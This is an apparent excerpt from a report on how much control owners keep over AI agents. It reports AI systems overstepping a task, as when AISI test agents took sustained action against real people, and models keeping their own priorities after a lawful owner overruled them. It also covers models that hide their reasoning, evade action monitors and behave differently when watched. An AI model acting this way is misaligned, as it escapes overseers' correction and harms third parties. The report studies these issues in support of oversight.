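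The commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, so a company's choice of developer can determine which trade-offs the company can later reconsider. Most people would be glad that a food company's AI system doesn't recommend running a contaminated line when money is tight. But the freight owner might have a lawful and sensible reason to overrule a system's priorities, and find that its recommendation stays the same.

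The experiment used deliberately simple prompts that described a company under pressure and asked what to do, so it doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that better prompts can't solve this problem. An owner can instead state a policy, such as keeping the regional routes unless they lose more than $100,000 a year, and ask the system to apply it. A model that resists pressure might follow such a policy without difficulty.

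In another experiment, both versions of Llama ranked five groups with competing claims on a business: shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. Each version ranked the groups 50 times for each of eight decisions, such as how to cut costs or whether to move a facility. Before training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42%. The rankings were still almost as far from treating all five groups equally as before. An owner who expected the trained version to be neutral would have got one that favoured customers over shareholders like her.

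These results suggest that some of the real authority the owner loses goes to the developer. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues for this more generally. People in organisations have their own ambitions, which create a gap between the right to command and the probability of being obeyed. The paper holds that an AI agent has no such ambitions, and so is a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, the actions open to it, and the data it uses to determine its own authority. On this view, the important gap is between the people who formally run an organisation and those who design and configure its agents.

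This helps correct the idea that power lost by the owner must have gone to the AI system. But "perfect instrument" is too strong, because developers don't fully control what their training produces. The misbehaviour that Redwood Research attributes to poor grading is one example. The freight system's developer probably never thought about the two ports. Through some general preference for volume, it may have influenced where the company went without controlling it. In that case, perhaps nobody controlled the choice of ports.

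### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to describe how power could shift among the many people and AI systems that may take part in an institution's decisions. Its basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

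One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. If a five-member committee sets a freight company's rates by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Committee | Only humans | Humans and AI systems | Only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
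| 3 humans, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When an AI system replaces the third human, the number and size of the coalitions stay the same. But the two remaining humans now need the support of an AI system to decide anything, while the three AI systems can decide without a human. The humans are worse off still if the AI systems are copies of one model and always agree, because the AI systems then win every vote regardless of what the humans want.

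This resembles the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has only one member, *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper on a related problem in logic, would call that member a dictator. But a single minimal coalition isn't always a sign of lost agency. A partnership that needs every partner's consent also has only one, made up of all the partners, so we need to know who the members are.

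The model includes three ways people could lose their power to decide. An organisation might automate them out of decisions, or let AI systems join the groups that decide, as in the committee. AI systems might also control the agenda by choosing which alternatives people see. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, since people wouldn't know about the options left out. Counting votes wouldn't reveal it either, because the committee could have five human members and ten all-human coalitions while an AI system drew up every list of rates they voted on.

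The model provides quantities to track, but it doesn't show how far any company or government has moved toward the end state. Applying it also requires deciding who counts as a member. If only formal rights count, the freight owner is the sole decisive member of her company, and the metrics would show no problem. An AI system may have the real authority in 93% of decisions, but someone has to measure that share before they can count coalitions on that basis.

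RAND suggests practical warning signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. Override rates need careful interpretation. In the warehouse model, an owner overrules her system when she knows the best option and it has proposed something else, which happens with probability *Ee*(1 − *a*). With a congruence of 0.95, the probability is 1.3% for the mediocre system and 0.3% for the very capable one. For the owner who believes congruence is 0.95 when it is 0.5, it is 2.9%. All three rates look low, but only the last owner has a serious problem. She would find it by counting only the proposals she had researched herself, since she would disagree with half of those instead of the one in twenty she expects.

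Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover their power to decide. AI systems would be in control and would have to choose to give it back. People might no longer have the necessary skills. And it would be costly and complex to remove AI systems from every structure that had come to depend on them. The first applies only if AI systems would refuse, which depends on their aims. The other two don't require hostile AI systems, but a determined organisation might overcome them if it spent enough. Klarna could return to human staff more easily because other companies still employed people who knew how to do the work. If an entire industry had automated the same jobs, its companies couldn't count on this.

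Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human participation in high-stakes decisions. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human would give people a veto, but it would do little to prevent rubber-stamping, because a human who approves everything satisfies the rule. Their advice that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making is probably more useful to the freight owner. For one week a year, her staff could price the regional loads and find new ones without the AI system. She would lose some money but find out whether anyone at the company could still do this work.

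## How closely people can follow and stop AI agents

The freight owner could find out whether her staff can take the work back by going a week without the AI system. The rest of the year, she has to notice when something goes wrong and stop it in time. Researchers have begun to measure how well people do both. Most of their data comes from programmers, who adopted AI agents early and whose tools record nearly every step.

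### The length and volume of the work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, most of them in software. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold each year. If this continues, models in late 2027 will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

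The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of up to that size would mean the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

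A time horizon also doesn't measure how long people leave an agent alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, a horizon of nearly five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an agent may need only minutes for work that takes a person hours. That speed also makes the work harder for people to follow.

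Time horizons may be much shorter on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. At a required success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. So the freight owner has better reason to trust her system with the price of a load, which she can check within days, than with the choice of ports.

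Even so, one person can already set an enormous amount of work going. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, moved it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude as the only engineer on the job. The original program had 535,496 lines, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

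Sumner would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to get through that many in 11 days, so most of the control must have come from something other than reading. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, mentions trial runs and "adversarial review", in which reviewers try to find fault with the work. A port is also unusually easy to judge, because the new program should do what the old one did, and anyone can run both and compare them. If the result had been bad, Sumner could have discarded it and kept the old version. The freight owner has no second company to compare hers with, and she can't undo a signed lease.

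### How much people review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

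The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. An AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

Percentages hide part of what happened, because the total was growing so fast. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the figures imply roughly the following:

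| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before because there were more reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and approvals without comments nearly tripled. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully or not at all. Half of the changes were already approved this way before the target, so AI didn't introduce rubber-stamping to this company.

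Code quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects.

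Reviewers checked AI-written changes rather than simply approving them. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The amount of review per change fell mainly because there was so much more to review, and the company then sent part of the excess to AI reviewers and automatic approval.

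*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less clear pattern in public software projects run by AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with it was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes from who they are and how they work.

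Even when a person does review a change, they may rely on an AI system's account of it. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% to decide which changes deserved their attention. This is probably sensible for someone with twice as much to read, but it gives the AI system some influence over what they consider, as the freight system had with its list of three warehouses.

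AI review raises the share of work that is inspected at all, to well over four-fifths at this company. The inspection condition also depends on how often the inspector recognises a bad change, which a count of reviews doesn't measure.

### Approving each step or stepping in

Programmers can also supervise an agent while it works. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking. New users did this in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

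Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. This is supervision by exception, which is how Frankfurt's driver controls a coasting car. If these users are supervising this way, they have not lost control by approving fewer actions. Approving every action can be worse, because a person who has clicked "yes" four hundred times may not read the next request. Interrupting the agent also tests whether it can be stopped.

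The interruption rate alone can't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. Interrupting 9% of turns could catch nearly all the mistakes if 10% of turns go wrong, but would miss at least three-quarters of them if 40% do. Many interruptions also don't catch a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

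People seem to be less involved in more complex work. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Humans appeared to have some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Usually it asked the user to choose between approaches or to provide test results or a password. These questions may alert a user to a problem they would never have noticed. But the agent decides what to raise, and if it is confidently wrong about what its user wants, it has no reason to ask. The user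 then has to find the mistake without its help.

Programmers do seem to have largely moved to supervision by exception. Turns are short, people can run the code to see whether it works, and they can usually return to an earlier version. Anthropic warns that the change may be slower or take a different form in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. The freight owner has made only half of the change, because she lets her system approve everything but isn't watching it and has never interrupted it.

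### Whether the reasons are visible

Suppose the owner did watch. She could read what her system does, such as the leases it signs, and she could read the reasoning it writes down beforehand, which researchers call its *chain of thought*. The reasoning is often more useful. A lease looks much the same whether the system chose it to save money or to raise its volume figures, and an owner who knows which it was can predict the next ten leases. She would probably have another AI system do the reading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent monitors another's actions and reasoning. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

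Both kinds of reading are becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. While testing new models for AISI, they tracked the properties that monitorability depends on and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

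One of these properties is that a model has to write its reasoning down to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI tested this with mathematics problems. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take such a student about six minutes. So a model can now do a fair amount of thinking that nobody can read.

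A model might also leave things out of the reasoning it does write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at this. Recent models are better at leaving things out when AISI tells them to, though they still have trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being asked.

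In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with better initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, can reason more without writing anything down. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues say that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This is awkward for the freight owner because reasoning that is harder to monitor comes with the general improvement she is paying for.

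The trend may not be inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its final answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in every case. These models were made for the test, and it is unclear whether developers of the largest models will adopt the method or whether it will keep working as models improve.

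Monitors that see only an agent's actions have also become less dependable. In AISI's simulations, recent models evaded these monitors more often than earlier models did. The tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a business, because the researchers told the models to try and switched off the safeguards of at least one. Even so, that model refused in 64% of the test rounds, according to 凤凰网. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

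It also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. If the freight system can do this too, an owner who tests it by planting offers will learn only how it behaves when it is being monitored.

### Stopping and undoing

Even if the owner sees that something is wrong and switches the system off within a second, its past actions keep their effects.

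| What the system has done | After the shutdown | What it would take to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a supplier | The supplier has the money | The supplier's agreement, or help from a bank or court |
| Deleted records | They are still gone | A backup that the system could not also delete |
| Told a customer that service is ending | The customer has read the message | Nothing; a correction may or may not win the customer back |
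| Signed a ten-year lease | The lease still binds the company | The landlord's agreement, usually at a price |
| Set up a monthly order, or passed work to another firm's agent | The orders and the work continue | Finding each one and cancelling it |

The last row shows that a shutdown may not even end everything the system started. To stop all of it, the owner needs a list of what the system started, preferably stored outside that system.

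AISI had to deal with this distinction in 2026, when it was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, they went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and strengthened its security, including by tightening limits on internet access and monitoring tests in real time, before it resumed most of its testing around the end of September. The pause prevented further incidents in those tests, but it couldn't undo what the agents had already done. AISI specialises in AI risks and still made these changes only after an incident, so an ordinary company's safeguards are probably no stronger.

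How much damage a system does before its owner stops it depends on how fast it acts and how long she takes to notice. The freight system signs about 10 contracts a day. If it starts signing bad ones at a random point in the month, the owner will find out from her monthly summary about 15 days later on average, after about 150 contracts. With a weekly summary, she would find out after about 35. Nearly all of the delay here is in finding out, although owners and regulators tend to ask about the off switch. Making the switch work in a second instead of an hour would prevent less than half a contract on average.

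Most of what agents do may be easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the 998,481 actions in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one that was. Irreversible actions are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. An agent that mainly signs contracts and pays suppliers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

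But if only one action in 125 is irreversible, a person could approve each of those and supervise the rest by exception. The requests would be rare enough for the person to read each one properly. The freight owner might be asked to approve only notices that end a customer's service and leases longer than a year.

If even that is too much, she can have the system delay irreversible actions. If every notice to a regional customer sits in an outbox for three days, she can cancel it by stopping the system and won't have to win the customer back. But she loses the deals that can't wait three days, and the delay protects her only if she checks the outbox. Someone also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. If the AI system decides, an action it wrongly treats as reversible will go through without anyone having seen it.

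### Results without review

Sumner read only a small part of the new version of Bun while Claude was writing it, but still had a great deal of control over the outcome. Sumner set the goal of moving Bun to Rust and reached it, and nobody else was going to make that move that summer. A low rate of review is therefore poor evidence that a principal has lost control, at least when there is another good way to check the result.

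It is unclear whether the software company's technology officer controlled the outcome. The officer set a goal, and the company met it two months early. But a person controls an outcome only if it wasn't going to happen anyway, and He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. The announcement may have mattered by prompting many of them to start, or they might have started that year regardless, as programmers at many other companies did. He and colleagues don't try to separate the two possibilities, and they couldn't easily have done so with a single company where everyone received the same email on the same day.

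To find out how much control people have over their agents, researchers would have to record what happens when people change their minds. The closest data in these studies comes from Anthropic, which found that in 5% of interruptions, users stopped Claude Code to change the requirements partway through a task. Anthropic did not measure how often those users then got what they asked for.

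## How agency law tests for control, and which human passes the test

Agency law identifies a principal by their *right of control*, the legal power to instruct an agent during the work, whether or not they use it. Programmers use this power when they stop an AI agent halfway through a task to change the requirements. The freight owner has barely instructed her system since she launched it. If she had hired a human manager on the same terms and left him alone just as much, she would still be his principal.

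### The right to give instructions

Under the Restatement's definition, which Kolt quotes, the manager, Ellis, is the owner's agent if the owner agrees that he will act on her behalf and under her control, and he agrees to do so. They don't need to have a written contract or use the word "agent".

Ellis differs from a dealer who sells her trucks because Ellis acts on her behalf. The dealer may do everything she asks, but he is in business for himself. Ellis also differs from a carrier she hires to take one load to the port for a fixed fee, because she controls how Ellis does his work. She can ring him in the middle of a negotiation and tell him to walk out. She can hold the carrier to his promise, but she can't order him onto a different road partway through the trip. The Restatement's commentary treats the power to give instructions during the work as the difference between a principal and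 someone who buys a service.

The owner passes the test even if she never makes the call, just as a client who leaves a whole lawsuit to her lawyer is still the client. This makes the legal test easier to pass than Frankfurt's, which required the driver to be watching the road and to have working brakes. If Ellis stopped answering his phone, the owner would still have the right to control him but would be unable to do so. Dunne is in much the same position, since she still owns her company but its system no longer takes her instructions.

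The rule makes sense for the law's purposes, because if owners stopped being principals by paying no attention, the most careless ones would bear the least responsibility. But it also means that being someone's principal is poor evidence of controlling what they do.

The right has some force because a principal who can't make an agent obey can still end the agency. Unlike John with Stacy, the owner can dismiss Ellis whenever she likes, though she may owe him compensation if she promised him five years in the job.

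### What an agent may do, and what binds the principal

Ellis has *actual authority* to do something if, when he does it, he reasonably believes from what the owner has said and done that she wants him to. This authority covers whatever the job requires, so if she tells him to run the regional routes, he can buy diesel without asking.

If she tells him only to keep the company solvent and make it grow, he probably isn't authorised to end the regional routes. Kolt explains that under the Restatement, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably, as a guide to what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask. Ellis knows that she built the company on those routes. If she remarks over dinner in the second year that she could never abandon those towns, his authority shrinks, even though her written instruction hasn't changed. An AI system given only the written instruction lacks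 that remark, and even one that has read all her email may not have been told which remarks count.

An agent can also bind a principal to something she has forbidden. Suppose the owner privately tells Ellis not to sign any lease longer than two years, and he signs one for ten. The landlord has seen the company introduce Ellis as its managing director and honour his signature on other leases. Ellis has *apparent authority*, because the landlord reasonably believes that he may sign and that belief comes from the company's conduct. The lease therefore binds the company, though it would not if the landlord had only Ellis's word that he could sign.

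Apparent authority can outlast a dismissal. A landlord who hasn't heard that Ellis has gone may still be entitled to rely on his signature, so the owner has to tell the people he dealt with. She would be wise to tell her suppliers when she switches off her AI system too, because those who have filled its orders for two years won't know that the next message from its account, perhaps sent by someone who stole the password, isn't from her.

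If Ellis buys six refrigerated trucks without any authority, the owner can still adopt the purchase afterwards. This is *ratification*, and it gives the purchase the same effect as if the owner had authorised it from the start. She can ratify by saying so, or by keeping and using the trucks once she knows about the deal. She has to accept all of the deal or none of it. If she didn't know the important facts, such as a price twice the market rate, her approval generally doesn't bind her, unless she knew she didn't have all the facts and went ahead anyway.

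An owner who reads "fleet expanded" in a two-page summary and carries on is close to that last case. Ratification lets a principal decide whether to accept an act after it has happened, which is valuable when she can't follow the work. But she has this choice only for acts outside the agent's authority, and a broad instruction leaves very few acts outside it.

Businesses already do something similar with software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a company head whose AI customer service tools sometimes quoted the wrong price. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the tools to prevent more errors. Like a principal deciding whether to ratify an agent's act, he had to choose between accepting the results and fighting his customers over them, though this wasn't strictly ratification because the tools were not agents.

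Ellis may also want to pass some of his work to a *sub-agent*, such as a broker who finds cargo for him. Kolt explains that Ellis may normally do this only if he reasonably believes the owner consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her and has to act to protect her interests. This rule keeps a principal's business from being run by someone she has never heard of. If Ellis does use a broker, he is responsible to the owner for what the broker does.

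An AI system may create sub-agents many times a day. Kolt asks whether these should report only to the AI agent that appointed them or also to the human at the top. Reporting to the human too seems better for control, because a sub-agent that reports only to the freight system can't warn the owner about that system. She could hardly read thousands of reports, but she could have sub-agents write to a log outside the system and ask her accountant to check it for disagreements.

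### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract

The freight system can't be in Ellis's legal position because an agent has to be a "person". Kolt notes that the Restatement defines a person as an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. An AI system can do neither, so the law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. If a legislature gave AI systems both capacities, they would satisfy the "other entity" part of the definition as it stands.

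Software can be an instrument and still make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The act calls such programs "electronic agents", but this is not what "agent" means in agency law. So the freight system's leases can bind the company even though the owner never saw them.

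In one respect, the owner may have less protection with an instrument than with Ellis. If a landlord knows that Ellis may not sign leases longer than two years and gets him to sign one anyway, the company can refuse the lease. An instrument has no authority to exceed, so whatever it does in the owner's name looks like her own act. A court might still protect her under another doctrine, such as the law of mistake, but it would then have to decide whose state of mind to examine.

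Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide this in 2020, in *Quoine v. B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from prices in other markets and left it with very few offers. B2C2's program then offered Ether at its fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed money as no longer having enough collateral, and it automatically bought Ether for them at the prices on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate.

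Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void, because someone who knows the other side is making a fundamental mistake can't hold them to the deal. But no human on either side knew about the trades as they happened.

The majority asked what the programmer, one of B2C2's founders, knew when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades, and whether he had designed it to profit from such a mistake. He had chosen the fallback price in case the market ran short of offers and had not foreseen these events, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning the facts. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

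The majority's approach suits a program that always gives the same answer to the same input, as B2C2's did. The programmer had settled in advance what it would do, so he had what this report calls control at launch, and his knowledge at that time was a reasonable substitute for knowledge at the time of the trade. The approach would suit the freight system badly, because nobody wrote a rule about ten-year leases and hundreds of people may have contributed to the training without thinking about freight. A court that looked only at what those people knew would nearly always find that nobody had the relevant knowledge. The trial judge had expressly left aside machines that might have minds of their own.

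Mance's question better suits an owner who learns of deals late. If her summary shows that the system has rented a warehouse for a hundredth of the usual rent, she can't easily claim she didn't notice. But his approach judges a deal in hindsight, which makes contracts less certain, and a firm that trades by machine needs to know which of last night's contracts it can rely on.

### Borrowing the duties without the status

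Agency law also gives a principal protections that she would otherwise have to write into her instructions. An agent must tell her what she would want to know. He must not take a secret benefit from her transactions, help the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for his own purposes. This duty of loyalty lets her keep her instructions short.

Kolt proposes carrying some of this over to AI agents, through both design and regulation. Developers could require an AI agent to disclose facts that may create a conflict of interest, and to keep its user's information confidential. The agent could be presumed disloyal, so that it has to explain how its actions serve the user. It could also be "humble", meaning that it is uncertain about its principal's goals and so asks more often. A humble freight system might have asked whether "grow" was meant to include leaving the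 regional towns.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are warier of the analogy. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software engineering for ways to do both. They see little point in managing software through incentives and penalties, as if it were a human agent. They also worry that treating software as a human representative helps people who want to argue that it has achieved general intelligence, or even consciousness.

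One of their main tools is the API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Suppose the company's bank accepts payment requests from the freight system only up to $50,000, and needs the owner's code for anything larger. This limit is stronger than an instruction to Ellis because the system can't make a larger payment without the code. Ellis can disobey an instruction, and apparent authority may then bind the company to what he did.

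But an API can't check the reason for a request. Kolt quotes Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that an agent is able to use delegated power for more purposes than he is allowed to. The bank's interface can check the amount of a $40,000 payment, but not its purpose. An API also doesn't constrain an AI agent that uses a website through a browser, reading the page and clicking as a person would.

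Desai and Riedl look to training for problems that an API can't address. They find that current computer science lacks concepts of loyalty and conflicts of interest, and say developers should make these part of how they align AI systems. They also want AI agents to explain their actions both before and after taking them, so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. This view is quite close to that of Kolt, who remarks that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem. But Desai and Riedl think that existing engineering and governance, with continual improvement in alignment, can meet the demands of law and society, whereas Kolt thinks AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure.

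One good reason to resist the analogy is that the system can't consent. Ellis could have turned the job down, but developers train an AI system to take on nearly any task that isn't harmful, so its "yes" means little. This rules the system out as a legal agent under the present definition. Consent matters less for control, because the requirement protects people from becoming agents against their will and marks when they take on duties. A person can control something that can't consent, as a driver does when steering a truck.

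The owner loses more from the system's lack of duties. If Ellis takes a secret payment from a landlord, the owner can generally recover the money from Ellis even if the lease was fair. If her system favors a landlord because its developer has a deal with him, she can't recover anything from the system and would need a claim against the developer, under their contract or on some other legal basis.

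The usual sanctions also have little effect on an AI system, because it has no job or money to lose. Developers might be able to build one that cared about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver objects, in a passage Kolt quotes, that such a program would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. That is the problem agency law exists to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they aren't competent at an unfamiliar task, which a penalty for disloyalty wouldn't fix.

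These objections apply to treating today's AI systems as legal agents, but not to using an agent's duties as a specification for software, because software doesn't have to consent to its specification. But someone has to have a reason to meet the specification, and for now that can only be one of the people or companies behind the system.

### Developer, deployer and user

Suppose the freight owner rents her system from a software company, which built it on another company's AI model. The model's maker is the *developer*, the software company is the *deployer*, and she is the *user*. Their contracts might divide the powers over the system like this:

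| | Developer | Deployer | Freight owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Sets general rules through training | Writes standing instructions for all its customers | Sets goals and gives tasks, within the others' rules |
| Update | Can replace the model | Can change the tools and choose another model | Can't |
| Restrict | Can forbid kinds of use | Can set limits and permissions | Can narrow her system's permissions, but not widen them |
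| Switch off | For everyone | For its own customers | For her own company |

The owner comes closest to passing agency law's test for control. The system does her company's business, and of the three, only she has the right to tell it during the work which warehouse to rent. The developer has more power over the system than she does, but no right to make her company's decisions. If all three held the same powers over Ellis instead of a machine, a court would readily call her the principal and treat the developer as something like the college that trained him.

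A developer, however, can change its system overnight, which a training college can't do to its graduates. Suppose the developer replaces the model, and the new one interprets "grow" slightly differently, so the system starts to prefer longer leases. The owner's instruction hasn't changed, and nobody at the developer thought about freight. She still has the right to correct the system, but she has to notice the change first, and the developer had the right to make it without asking her. Her right to give instructions gives her less control if somebody else can change how the system interprets them.

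Courts have dealt with divided control in cases where one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (House of Lords, 1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver. The hiring firm could tell the driver which cargo to move, but not how to work the crane. The driver testified that he took orders from nobody. Although the contract named the firm as his employer, the Lords found that the harbour authority was still his employer when his careless driving injured someone, because it had kept the right to control how he worked the crane.

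Under the same approach, we would ask who had the right to control a particular act rather than the system as a whole. If the freight system leaves the regional towns because the owner told it to pursue growth above all, the owner had the relevant control. If it signs the same lease twice because of a flaw in the model, only the developer had the right to correct that flaw. Many decisions have both kinds of cause. A choice between two ports depends on the owner's goal and on how the model weighs volume against risk, and it may be impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

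An AI agent may also serve someone else's interests without its owner's knowledge. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents don't by default show the single-minded loyalty to their users that the law expects of human agents. An AI agent might use its user's confidential information to train new models or produce personalised advertising. In the freight company, the deployer could add a standing instruction to prefer warehouses owned by its business partners, and the owner would then be sharing her agent with a principal she didn't know about.

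A human agent may sometimes serve two sides, as when an estate agent acts for both buyer and seller, but only if he deals honestly with both and both agree. This suggests that the freight owner could bargain for the right to see the deployer's standing instructions, to receive notice of updates, and to stay on the old model for 90 days while she compares its choices with the new one's. These terms might give her more control than a longer instruction would, because they cover changes that her own instruction can't prevent.

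### Permission to act on another firm's website

The freight owner's system also has to use other people's websites. She can let it use her account with a port's booking service, but the port may not want AI agents there. The leading American case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

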